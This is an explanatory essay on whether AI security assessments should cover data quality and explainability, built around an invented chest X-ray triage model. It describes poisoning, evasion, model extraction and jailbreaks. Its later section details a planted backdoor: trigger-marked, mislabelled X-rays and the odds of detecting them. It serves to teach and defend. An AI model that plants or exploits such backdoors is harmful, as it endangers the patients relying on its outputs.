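# Should data quality, interpretability and explainability be part of the security assessment of AI systems?

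## What is the disagreement about?

In a security assessment, an examiner judges how well a computer system withstands attack. Examiners traditionally look at three properties, called the CIA triad: confidentiality (only people with permission can see information), integrity (only people with permission can change it) and availability (the system works when its users need it). A developer trains a machine learning system on examples instead of writing out its rules. The system can therefore resist every attack and still give wrong answers because the examples were wrong, or give answers that nobody can explain because nobody wrote the rules. Standards bodies, regulators and researchers disagree over whether security examiners should therefore also judge the quality of the data, the interpretability of the model and the explainability of its outputs, or leave them to other assessments.

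Suppose a hospital uses a model to score chest X-rays by urgency and move the high-scoring ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The hospital encrypts its images, its training data and the model. Nobody has altered a file, and the system has never been down. But the model was trained on images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no finding", and many of those labels are wrong because of honest mistakes made when they were first put together. No doctor in the hospital can say why the model put one patient ahead of another. The disagreement is about whether a security assessor should pass this system.

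The hospital is invented, but tools of this kind already screen scans for suspected urgent findings and move them up the list, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*. In one deployment it describes, the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. Britain's health service is bringing in AI for chest X-rays through a £21 million fund. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a method for deciding which of the software's findings should lead to a faster report.

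Wrong labels also occur in practice. The large public collections of chest X-rays hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many for doctors to label by hand, so their makers mostly used programs to pick out the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The program labelled that patient's X-ray as pneumonia. When two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two collections, each of them agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. That is a lot of doubtful labels, even allowing for two limits of the check. The sample held equal numbers from six label classes instead of the natural mix, so the result is not an error rate for the collections as a whole. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a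 fifth of the images, so some of the apparent errors are X-rays on which competent readers differ.

Oakden-Rayner (2019) explains in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* why ordinary testing can miss the problem. If developers test a model on held-back images from the same collection, the test labels come from the same process and contain the same kinds of mistake. A model that has learned to reproduce the mistakes then scores well. So even if the accuracy figures in the hospital's files are genuine and unaltered, an assessor may learn little from them about how the model will do with patients.

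### The terms

The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability needs some adapting to fit machine learning systems. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) sort the attacks specific to AI under these three headings. In an attack on confidentiality, the attacker sends a model many carefully chosen inputs and works out from the answers how to copy it or whose records it was trained on. In an attack on availability, the attacker uses an input built to make the model compute for so long that it stalls. Attacks on integrity include data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training data to change how the trained model behaves, and evasion, in which the attacker makes small changes to an input that produce a large error in the output.

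Evasion doesn't change any stored files, so even an assessor who keeps strictly to the triad should test the hospital's model on doctored X-rays as well as check the files for tampering. Passing those tests would not show that the labels are correct, because integrity concerns interference, not truth. A wrong label still has its integrity if no unauthorised person has changed it.

Whether the label is right is a matter of data quality, which means how well data suit their purpose. Data quality is usually judged by correctness, completeness, relevance and representativeness, and the public X-ray collections have problems with each. To check correctness, Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, in the ChestX-ray14 collection and found that most of them showed air trapped under the skin, a different condition with a similar name. Labels taken from radiologists'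 reports can also be incomplete, because radiologists often leave out a finding that everyone already knows about.

Data can lack relevance to a model's task even when its labels are defensible. Of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled as showing a collapsed lung that Oakden-Rayner checked, 80% showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung. The label may be defensible, but a model meant to find urgent cases would learn largely from patients who had already been treated. Data can also be unrepresentative. Patients under 40 made up 6.3% of the images that Rafferty and Rajan used from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Their model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for those patients and 0.72 for patients aged 40 to 64.

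Interpretability and explainability are harder to define because official bodies use the words differently. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023, uses explainability to mean a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability to mean the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. Bezombes and colleagues, borrowing from earlier ENISA work, call an algorithm explainable if a human such as a developer or an auditor can understand its decisions and then explain them to an end user. A technical account of the hospital's model that only engineers could follow might satisfy NIST's definition of explainability but would fail the second.

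NIST (2021) argued from experimental psychology that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to the web edition, so its wording may change again.

From here on, interpretability means how well a person can understand how a model works from its structure or internals. Explainability means how well someone can give a person the reasons for a model's output in a usable form. These definitions partly reverse NIST's. NIST places descriptions of a model's mechanisms under explainability, but here they fall under interpretability. NIST also suggests addressing poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction, which counts as an explanation here.

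A scoring rule that adds up points for five visible signs is interpretable because a doctor can work through it by hand. A deep neural network computes its score from a very large number of values set in training, and nobody can read its reasoning from them in the same way. Developers often add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. For X-rays, this is typically a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that contributed most to the score.

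A heat map does not always amount to a usable reason. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had started using such a tool in January 2025, a few months before the interviews began. Doctors found the map helpful when it marked a single abnormality. When it marked many, one of them was left "scratching my head" and could not decide. (The clinic is better placed than the invented hospital: it tested the tool locally before use, and a radiologist still reads every X-ray.)

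Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets the claims made about it. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements of a law or standard, and it can include a security assessment. Assessments differ in depth. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, for example, has three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high), which determine how rigorous the evaluation must be.

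Even in a deep assessment, assessors have to test the right claim, though. Access logs and cryptographic checksums support the claim that no unauthorised person has altered the labels, but however rigorous those checks are, they add no confidence that the labels are correct. For that, somebody who can read X-rays has to look at the X-rays. One of the Singapore doctors wanted this second kind of assurance when asking Kuang and colleagues what gold standard the tool's accuracy figures were based on.

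### ENISA's narrow and broad scopes

Bezombes and colleagues describe the disagreement in the form that best fits the hospital's case, as one between a narrow and a broad scope for the cybersecurity of AI. The narrow scope covers protecting AI components and their associated data and processes against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, throughout the system's life. The broad scope adds what the study calls trustworthiness features, namely data quality, oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability. The list does not include interpretability under that name.

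ENISA's study adopts the narrow reading but also analyses the broad one. Its executive summary describes this choice as "a broad view of cybersecurity", so people on either side can quote the study. The reason given for going beyond the narrow scope is that the two sets of requirements overlap. For example, human oversight of an AI system serves general monitoring, but it can also reveal abnormal behaviour caused by a cyberattack. Similarly, a data quality process adds to the basic protection of data.

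Security problems and data quality problems can be hard to tell apart. Bezombes and colleagues list pictures mislabelled "deliberately or unintentionally", such as a dog labelled as a wolf, among the faults that data procedures should keep out. The picture and the label are the same in both cases, but only deliberate mislabelling involves an attacker.

Europe's standards committees already divide their work this way. Within the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, one joint committee handles cybersecurity in the narrow sense, and another handles AI, including trustworthiness and data quality. In *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the study, ENISA asked such committees to coordinate, partly because it worried about duplicate standards.

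American bodies have tended to list these properties separately. NIST defines a secure AI system by the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and lists "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. The US bank regulator's framework for examiners, OCC (2026), has separate headings for data governance, for cybersecurity, and for reporting and transparency.

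The question also arises in incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part of its guidance for cyberattacks and possibly a second for the other kinds of harm.

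On the narrow scope, then, the assessor should pass the hospital's system. On the broad scope the assessor should not, or at least not before somebody has repaired the labels and found a way to give doctors reasons. But a narrow pass is no argument for using the system. NIST says outright that systems which are secure but inaccurate are undesirable, and it would be odd for anyone to defend a triage tool that learned from bad labels. What people dispute is which examiner should stop it, with what expertise, and what the hospital's managers may conclude when the security examiner has not. (European law has its own answer to that last question, in the AI Act.)

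### Four roles a property can play

Whether explainability belongs in the security assessment is closer to four questions than one, because a property can play quite different roles in the assessment.

It can be a security goal, meaning something that security exists to protect. The integrity of the hospital's labels is one such goal. An intruder who changes "collapsed lung" to "no finding" in the training files has defeated that goal, even if the hospital notices in time and no patient is harmed.

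A property can instead serve as a security control, a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Suppose the hospital asks a radiologist to reread a random sample of labels before each retraining. The hospital would have reason to do this data quality check anyway, but it also works as a security control to the extent that it finds labels an intruder has changed.

The disagreement is also about the evidence an assessor uses. Suppose a heat map shows that the model gave an X-ray a low urgency score because of a small mark in the corner of the image, far from the lungs. The assessor might suspect a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. But the cause might be innocent. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from, using only the pixels, and it was almost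 always right. They suspect that it picked up on things like text markers and differences between scanners. A model that relies on a corner mark may have learned a similar shortcut without any attacker being involved, so the heat map gives the assessor a reason to investigate but can't show on its own whether there is a backdoor.

Finally, a property can be a requirement that the hospital must meet for reasons other than security. A patient with pneumonia who was left waiting at the bottom of the list has a fair claim to know why, and the doctor who must answer needs reasons in a usable form. That claim would hold even if there were no attackers, and checking for this is a useful way to recognise the role.

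The role explainability plays affects how the hospital's model is assessed and by whom. If explainability is a security goal, the model fails the security assessment, however well defended it is. If it is only a control, the hospital can offer another control that stops the same attacks. If it is evidence, the assessor needs enough of it to support the security claims, and perhaps nobody else needs to see it. If it is a separate requirement, the model may still fail, but someone who knows about patients' rights or clinical safety would make that judgement.

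Bezombes and colleagues draw one of these distinctions when they say that documentation is not in itself a security requirement but matters as a security control. Oversight that reveals an attack, which they give as an example, is also a control. The study also describes how security measures can reinforce data quality, through checks on the source and integrity of data and limits on access to it. These links give security people and data people good reasons to talk to each other, but they don't make data quality or oversight a goal of security, just as good eyesight is useful in a guard without being a goal of security.

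Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the roles of goal, control and evidence. One person says that explainability is not a security property, meaning that a model can be opaque without an attacker having broken anything. Another replies that an explanation can expose a tampered model. Both may be right, because the first is talking about goals and the second about evidence. People who keep the roles separate can still disagree about whether to add to the list of goals, and about how well data checks and explanations work as controls or evidence. The second question is empirical, and the answer may differ among the three properties.

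## Are confidentiality, integrity and availability enough for AI systems?

Whether the list of security goals needs additions depends on how much of AI the existing three already cover, and they cover a good deal. Of the two attacks on confidentiality already described, copying a model through its answers is called model extraction, and working out whose records it was trained on is called membership inference. Membership inference on the hospital's triage model could reveal that a patient had a lung disease. Bezombes and colleagues also count ordinary leaks under confidentiality, such as a supplier with poor security exposing the model's parameters. They add that querying a model can be a first step towards other attacks, since knowing how it behaves makes it easier to fool or poison.

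*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Most of its headings match ENISA's.

| Attack | What the attacker does to the triage model | ENISA's heading | NIST's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copies the model by querying it | Confidentiality | Privacy |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data | Confidentiality | Privacy |
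| Evasion | Alters an X-ray slightly so that its score changes a lot | Integrity | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Alters training images or labels | Integrity | Integrity or availability |
| Resource-exhausting input | Sends an image built to take very long to process | Availability | Availability |

The change from confidentiality to privacy reflects a difference between AI systems and older ones. Even if a developer keeps the training images encrypted throughout, the trained model's outputs can still reveal some of them. Confidentiality therefore has to cover the model's outputs as well as its training data.

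Poisoning appears under two NIST headings because "availability" has changed its meaning in AI security. If an attacker scrambles so many labels that the hospital's scores become worthless, the server still runs and still scores every X-ray within seconds. An ordinary IT department would call that system available, but AI security researchers often call the attack an availability attack. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) notes in a footnote that the common "availability" attacks on AI result from violating the integrity of the system's output on a large scale. Its example is a spam filter that an attacker has manipulated into blocking legitimate messages. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, who work at Germany's federal office for information security, kept the usage because the field had already adopted it.

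The difference between violating integrity and violating availability can come down to how many answers are wrong. Making the model miss one chosen patient's pneumonia violates integrity, while making it useless for everybody violates availability. The triad covers all the attacks in the table partly because people have broadened the meanings of its terms. If "available" means "gives useful answers", then unintentional labelling mistakes could arguably make a system unavailable too.

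### The older dispute over the triad

Security specialists were arguing about confidentiality, integrity and availability long before anyone applied the terms to neural networks. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as preserving these three properties, and adds a note that authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability can also be involved. Non-repudiation means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same wording, which Fraunhofer's *Information Security* reproduces. Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* proposes adding authenticity and non-repudiation to the three core properties.

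The note gives an assessor permission to look further but no rule about when to do so. One assessor could fail the hospital's model on reliability, and another could leave reliability out and pass it. (Read literally, even integrity might fail the labels, because the standard defines it as accuracy and completeness.)

In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, Parker (1995) argues for six elements of information security: availability, utility, integrity, authenticity, confidentiality and possession. Parker had collected and studied more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse. For each element, Parker describes a loss that it covers and the other five do not. Anyone who agrees that information security should deal with that loss then has to accept the element.

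In the example for utility, someone encrypts the only copy of a file and the key is accidentally lost. The file is still there, complete and secret, but useless. In the example for possession, burglars take every copy of a company's files and demand a ransom without reading any of them. In the example for authenticity, a distributor replaces an obscure publisher's name on a book with a famous one. The text is complete, but the publisher's name is false.

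Parker's terms fit the X-rays surprisingly well. Integrity for Parker means completeness and soundness, while authenticity means conformity to fact and reality, and Parker complained that security people had wrongly treated authenticity as part of integrity. An untouched label that reads "emphysema" over a picture of air trapped under the skin has integrity but no authenticity. Pictures of collapsed lungs that doctors have already drained lack utility, which Parker defines as fitness for a purpose. The framework covers accidents as well as deliberate acts. The hospital would therefore already fail on data quality under a 1995 security framework that has nothing to do with AI. The framework applies much less to explainability, unless one argues that a score without reasons is less useful to a doctor.

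The cases are weak in that they depend heavily on narrow definitions. ISO/IEC 27000 requires available information to be usable as well as accessible, so the file with the lost key is unavailable and utility isn't needed as a separate element. The standard's "accuracy" likewise covers much of what Parker means by authenticity. Possession adds more. In Parker's example of pirated software, the owner loses exclusive control although secrecy is rarely the issue, and a stolen copy of a model is much the same kind of loss. The word "preserve" also raises a question, because labels that were wrong from the first day had no authenticity to lose. Parker would probably not have accepted that excuse, since the list of threats includes entering and using false data. Parker's later handbook chapter, *Toward a New Framework for Information Security*, again calls the triad inadequate.

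In *Defining Information Security*, the philosophers Lundgren and Möller (2017) doubt that any list of properties can define information security. They treat the triad as a definition, under which information is secure if and only if all of it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They then look for cases where information is secure without all three properties, or has all three and is still insecure.

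Some things are secure without having all three of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A time lock protects what is behind it by making it unavailable. The Svalbard seed vault, which stores seeds in case of a catastrophe, would be no less secure if nobody could reach the seeds for a while. For integrity, they imagine an artwork that anybody may rearrange, like fridge-magnet poetry. This example is less convincing because it shows only that change can be harmless, while the definition of integrity they quote is about accuracy, which doesn't apply to a magnet poem.

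Something can have confidentiality, integrity and availability and still be insecure. Lundgren and Möller imagine a variation on the case of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency. In their version, he has permission to read every document he collects, but has a traffic accident on the way to hand them over, and the agency recovers everything unread. No unauthorised person has seen or changed anything, yet it would be strange for the agency to deny that there had been a breach. They also imagine somebody who takes a system administrator's children hostage, and so controls the system even before giving any orders.

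These cases are a stronger objection to the triad as a description of a secure state than as a guide for assessors. An assessor asks whether an attacker could break confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a disloyal insider or a blackmailed administrator is one way that could happen. Lundgren and Möller would keep the triad as a rule of thumb.

By their own definition, a thing is secure for a given stakeholder if every agent has "just the appropriate access" to every part of it, judged by that stakeholder's needs. On the plainest reading, the hospital's system meets this definition, because the labelling program was supposed to write the labels, the staff were supposed to read them, and nobody else gained access.

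But the definition can easily be read the other way. The imagined Snowden had permission he shouldn't have had, and one could say the same of a labelling program that reads "no pneumonia" as "pneumonia". Similarly, if the reasons for a score are part of the system and doctors need them, doctors who cannot see them lack appropriate access. The answer then depends on what "appropriate" means. Lundgren and Möller accept that their definition leaves this open and argue that no fuller one would suit every organisation. For AI, their definition adds the question of whom a system is secure for, because a stolen model mainly hurts the company that built it, while a successful membership inference hurts the patient.

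Lundgren and Möller also explain why they would not simply lengthen the list. An earlier proposal added responsibility, integrity (of people), trust and ethicality, but they reply that a criminal organisation might keep its information secure through fear and revenge instead. The same objection could be made to adding explainability, since a spam filter that nobody can explain may be entirely secure for the company that runs it.

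### Goals added for AI

For chatbots and other generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. A common method is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a chatbot give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The taxonomy covers ways of getting round the restrictions but not what the person then does with the answer.

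Putting jailbreaks under a fourth goal seems more convenient than necessary. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives, in line with what the attacker wants, and a jailbroken chatbot does that. Jailbreaks seemed to need their own heading because the chatbot's answer may be prompt, accurate, free of private data and exactly what the user asked for, yet somebody else may be hurt.

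Including misuse enablement widens the definition of AI security somewhat, but misuse still involves an attacker. The same taxonomy excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker. The wider definition hardly affects the hospital's model, which only scores images. If the hospital added a chatbot to draft reports, its assessor would have to try jailbreaks but would have no more reason to reread the labels.

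*AI Security Map*, by Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese firm KDDI Research, goes further and divides the subject into two parts. The first covers the properties an AI must have inside an information system, which include confidentiality, integrity and availability as well as explainability and fairness of outputs. The second covers harms to people and society, such as violations of privacy or copyright. For each element, the map lists the possible harms, the attacks and other causes behind them, and the countermeasures.

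The order of cause and effect matters here. In the map, breaches of the triad damage the other elements inside the system, and that damage then reaches people. So explainability counts because an attack can spoil it, as when someone tampers with the hospital's model and its heat maps stop meaning anything. The hospital's doctors, however, had no usable reasons on the day the system was installed, with the triad intact. A causal chain that starts from a breach does not reach their complaint. (Kato and colleagues do allow for harm without any attack on the AI, but the case they have in mind is someone misusing a system that works properly.)

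Security vendors have gone further. The *CIA+EFT Framework* gives explainability, fairness and traceability the same status as the triad, so that company boards have one vocabulary for security and for other AI failures. A shared vocabulary may well help a board, but it doesn't make every term in it a security goal. Berghoff and colleagues had already taken a broad view while keeping three goals, listing interpretability, robustness and documentation among the further aspects that an assessment must cover. Their reason for including interpretability is sound. If people cannot understand why a model makes its predictions, they cannot be entirely sure that it works correctly, even when nobody is attacking it.

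Under Parker's method, an addition such as explainability is justified only if it covers a loss that the triad doesn't. If an attacker changes the software that draws the heat maps but leaves the scores alone, doctors see false reasons for true scores. This violates the integrity of the heat map, which is an output like any other. Deleting the heat map violates availability. The only case left for explainability alone is a model that never had usable reasons, where no attacker has taken anything away.

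Fairness is a similar case. Rigging the training data so that the model does worse for one group is poisoning, but a model can also do worse for patients under 40 simply because the data included few of them, with no attack involved. Traceability has a stronger case for being a security goal, since accountability already appears in the ISO note, but it mostly helps people find out who changed what, which makes it a control. Anyone who wants to make explainability or fairness a security goal therefore has to argue that security covers more than attacks, as Parker did for accidents.

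### The triad over data, model and output

The reply to these proposals is that three goals are enough if assessors apply them to all of an AI system's data, model and outputs. Much of what Bezombes and colleagues write supports this. They argue that AI is in essence software, so measures that protect software can protect AI too, given some guidance. Poisoning, for example, is a form of data manipulation, which existing standards already address without using the word "poisoning". But they also say that the opacity of some models may hinder ordinary software quality assurance, and that existing standards do not fully cover tracing data and components through their life cycles.

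Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), a group that includes cryptographers, express the reply mathematically in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They keep the triad and use it for safety as well as security. For them, safety concerns unintentional harm from the model's own shortcomings, and security concerns intentional harm. As is usual in cryptography, they first define what a system should do when nobody interferes, and then how well it holds up when somebody does.

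Their model of an AI system has two stages. In learning, the system draws data from some source and trains a model on it. In inference, it takes a prompt, context and the model, and returns a result. A function φ (phi) then takes the prompt, context and result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and false otherwise. For the hospital, the prompt would be an X-ray and the result its urgency score.

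The first definition is completeness. A system is p-complete if, with nobody interfering, φ comes out true with probability at least p, whatever efficient procedure chooses the inputs. The second is security, which they set up as a game. An attacker chooses the prompt and may also have other powers, such as seeing the model, querying it, adding training data or slipping in false context. The attacker wins if φ comes out false. A further condition throws out trivial wins, such as teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The attacker's advantage is:

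advantage = (probability that the attacker wins) − (1 − p)

The last term is the rate at which the system fails without an attacker. A system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

Suppose a triage model is wrong 5% of the time when left alone, and an attacker can raise its error rate to 30%. The attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05, or 0.25. A second model, trained on bad labels, is wrong 40% of the time, and an attacker can raise that to 45%, for an advantage of 0.05. The second model is far more secure by this measure, although the first serves patients better even under attack. A model that is always wrong is perfectly secure, because nobody can make it worse. This is the right result if security means resistance to attack, even though it sounds absurd.

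The three goals change when they are applied to AI systems. For the confidentiality of training data, Villa and colleagues examine an existing test in which the attacker offers two versions of one training item, a coin flip decides which one the model is trained on, and the attacker has to guess which it was. They prove that a classifier secure in this sense could not tell cats from dogs, because the test treats every training item as secret, and a model that reveals nothing about its training data has learned nothing from it. In practice the conflict is milder, because developers accept some leakage and try to limit it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a family of methods that bounds how much any one record can affect the model, along with tests that measure how much information leaks.

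Villa and colleagues respond by moving both confidentiality and availability into φ. A result that reveals private information, for example, counts as invalid. The triad remains in name, but the only way to win the game is to produce an invalid result.

That simplification seems to miss model copying. A rival company could send the hospital's model a hundred thousand X-rays, get a correct score for each, and train a copy on them. Every result is valid, so the rival never wins the game as currently defined, even though this is the first attack in the table above. Letting φ take a whole history of queries as input could fix the definition. Without that change, a triad based on single outputs covers the model less well than the old one did.

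### Does every wrong answer violate output integrity?

Villa and colleagues sometimes write as if integrity covered errors that no attacker caused. They say it protects against incorrect or unreliable responses as well as tampering, and one of their examples of harm is a wrong sum that misleads a student. By that wording, the hospital's bad scores violate integrity. But they also specify that if the attacker has corrupted nothing, the problem is one of safety, and their formula subtracts the errors a system makes by itself. So if a patient with pneumonia gets a low score because of an honest labelling mistake, that is a failure of integrity but not of security. This is consistent, but it means that whether a failure counts as a security failure depends on whether an attacker caused it, and the triad contributes rather little to that distinction.

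Explainability can be included in φ in the same way. Villa and colleagues note that an answer can be correct but useless, as when an assistant, asked about the next meeting, replies that it is the one after the current meeting. A hospital could decide that a score without usable reasons is useless to its doctors and write that into φ. Its present model would then fail on completeness, even without an attack. An attacker who later removed the reasons from a better model would breach its security. The mathematics does not require the hospital to include reasons in φ, because φ depends on the application and somebody has to choose it.

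Output integrity would be too broad a security goal if it covered every wrong answer, whether or not an attacker caused it. Machine learning systems will make wrong predictions once in a while, as Bezombes and colleagues remark, so none could ever be secure under this definition. An assessor could set a tolerable error rate, but for pneumonia that means weighing missed cases against false alarms, which is a clinical judgement. A hospital that learned only that its output integrity had failed would also not know whether to look for an intruder or seek clinical help.

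Even with the attacker in the definition, the security assessor cannot ignore ordinary errors. The assessor needs p to work out how much damage an attacker adds. Bezombes and colleagues make the related practical point that if users know a system's normal precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds), unusual values may alert them to an attack.

Villa and colleagues acknowledge that φ cannot be written as a program. For chest X-rays, the nearest substitute is a panel of radiologists, who do not always agree. If the developers estimate p from test labels that contain the same mistakes as the training labels, they might believe that the model is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. If radiologists then found 30% of scores wrong during a trial attack, the attacker's contribution would appear to be 25 percentage points instead of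 10. For evasion, the assessor can avoid this problem by scoring the same X-ray before and after doctoring it and comparing the scores. Poisoning is harder to assess because, if the attacker got in before training, there may be no clean model to compare with, and the assessor must rely on labels that somebody has checked.

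## Is bad data a security failure when nobody attacked?

Nobody attacked the hospital's labels, so whether they count as a security failure depends partly on what integrity means. Security people use the word in two senses. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes both in *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security). In the tampering sense, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority. In the accuracy sense, they have integrity if they are correct and complete from collection to deletion, so an honest mistake violates integrity as much as a malicious change does.

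Official definitions of integrity differ on this. US federal law uses the tampering sense, defining integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, according to Sinclair College's *Integrity*. ATIS's *integrity*, a telecoms glossary entry, gives both senses but notes that formal security work uses the narrower one about modification.

ISO/IEC 27000 takes the accuracy sense. The final draft of its 2026 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, still defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, with no mention of authority or alteration. It also counts human error, fire and flood as threats to information, alongside espionage and sabotage. The objection to Parker's authenticity, that nobody can preserve what was never there, has less force here. According to the draft, organisations can suffer when information "lacks or loses integrity",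 which seems to cover labels that were wrong from the start. (The draft no longer has the note about authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability, so an assessor who wants to look beyond the triad can't rely on it.)

ISO's wording already includes two parts of data quality, correctness and completeness, in the triad, so the hospital's labels fail on integrity. It does not cover relevance or representativeness, because a dataset can contain X-rays of already treated lungs, or too few patients under 40, without any record being wrong or incomplete.

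Checks for tampering cannot test whether data are accurate, because they only test whether the data have changed. The usual check uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If anybody changes even one label, the function gives a different string. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from a European standards body, describes the steps. The owner of the data computes the hash values and signs them digitally, so that nobody else can replace them unnoticed. Later, a verifier checks the signature, hashes the data again and compares the results. If they match, the data have not changed since the owner computed the signed values.

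ETSI writes that this procedure can prove the correctness as well as the integrity of data, but it can prove only that the data match the signed version. The function would process the word "emphysema" in the same way whether or not the patient had emphysema. If the hospital signed its collection with wrong labels in it, every later check will pass as long as the data don't change. If a radiologist then corrects a label, the check will fail even though the data have improved. Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand address this in joint guidance by asking whoever revises the data to sign the new version (ASD's ACSC, 2025).

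To protect a whole data supply chain, ETSI recommends that signatures cover the raw data, the exact preprocessing, the training settings and the test results. Verifying all of that essentially means training the model again, which is expensive. A hospital that did this would know that its model came from its data, but not whether the data were right.

### Four faulty X-ray collections

Suppose the hospital trains its model on 100,000 X-rays from several other hospitals and signs hash values for the whole collection on the day it arrives. The collection could go wrong in at least four ways.

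Tired annotators might have mislabelled 3,000 of the X-rays at random before delivery. The data would then be inaccurate, and so of poor quality, but nobody would have tampered with it and the hash check would pass. A radiologist who reread a random 1,000 of the X-rays would find about 30 of the mistakes. If the mistakes were spread evenly over hospitals, dates and diagnoses, that would suggest carelessness but not prove it, because an attacker who only wants a worse model can also spread errors evenly. ETSI lists diluting useful data with noise as one method of attack.

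A scanner fault leaves a different pattern. Suppose bad calibration at one hospital makes all its X-rays too pale, so that healthy lungs look cloudy even though their labels are right. This is also a failure of accuracy without tampering. A radiologist who was only checking labels might not mention it, but a technician who compared the average brightness of each hospital's images would probably see it quickly. That comparison needs data provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it. ETSI mentions malicious manipulation of sensors as a source of bad data. The pattern points to the scanner, but only the scanner's maintenance records could show whether somebody had changed its settings on purpose.

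Now suppose that the annotators and scanners did well, but an intruder flips 3,000 labels, chosen at random, after the collection has arrived. Integrity has failed in both senses. The hash check catches the change, and the access logs may show who made it. But the radiologist who rereads 1,000 X-rays again finds about 30 wrong labels, which look exactly like the annotators' honest mistakes. An intruder with a particular aim would leave more of a pattern, for instance by changing only "pneumonia" to "no finding". But a faulty labelling program could leave the same kind of pattern, because it misreads the same wording in the same way each time.

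In the last version, an attacker who works for one of the suppliers slips 30 X-rays into the delivery. Each shows pneumonia but is labelled "no finding", and each has a small square in one corner. A model trained on them may learn to give a low score to any X-ray with the square. This may not violate integrity in the tampering sense, since the supplier had permission to provide X-rays and the hospital signed what it received. In the accuracy sense, 99.97% of the labels are still right. The radiologist has only about a 26% chance of seeing any of the 30.

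Testing the model on held-back X-rays would not help much either, because a backdoored model performs well on most inputs, including the user's validation data (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*). A search for marks that always appear with the same label might find the square, which would be the best evidence of intent in any of these collections. But the same 30 files could have come from a clinic whose scanner stamps a square on every image and whose clerk entered "no finding" whenever a report was late.

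So the images and labels alone do not establish the cause in any of the four cases. Hash values, access logs, and maintenance and provenance records are better evidence, but a hospital has to start keeping most of them before anything goes wrong.

As a rule of thumb for systems already in use, ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that a slow decline in a model's accuracy is more likely to come from drift, a natural change in the incoming data, and an abrupt decline from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but drift can also be abrupt. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A new scanner installed over a weekend could also cause a sudden decline, and a patient attacker could degrade the model gradually.

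### Sorting failures by intent

Like Villa and colleagues, many specialists would sort these cases by intent, treating attacks as security problems and everything else as data quality or safety problems. Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, divided machine learning failures this way, listing eleven intentional failures, in which somebody tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. They record whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but for all six unintentional failures they record "Safety of the system" instead. Mislabelled training data are not among the six, but two come close to the scanner fault. In one, the system fails on noisy or tilted images, and in the other, it meets conditions it was not trained for.

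They define integrity in the tampering sense, meaning that only authorised parties can modify the system. Yet they also observe that seven of the eleven attacks, including poisoning, need not violate access rights in the traditional sense. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. People corrupted it by chatting to it, as any user could. Permission therefore can't be what separates attacks from accidents. Intent is a better test, and it also covers the 30 planted X-rays, which the supplier was entitled to send but not to rig.

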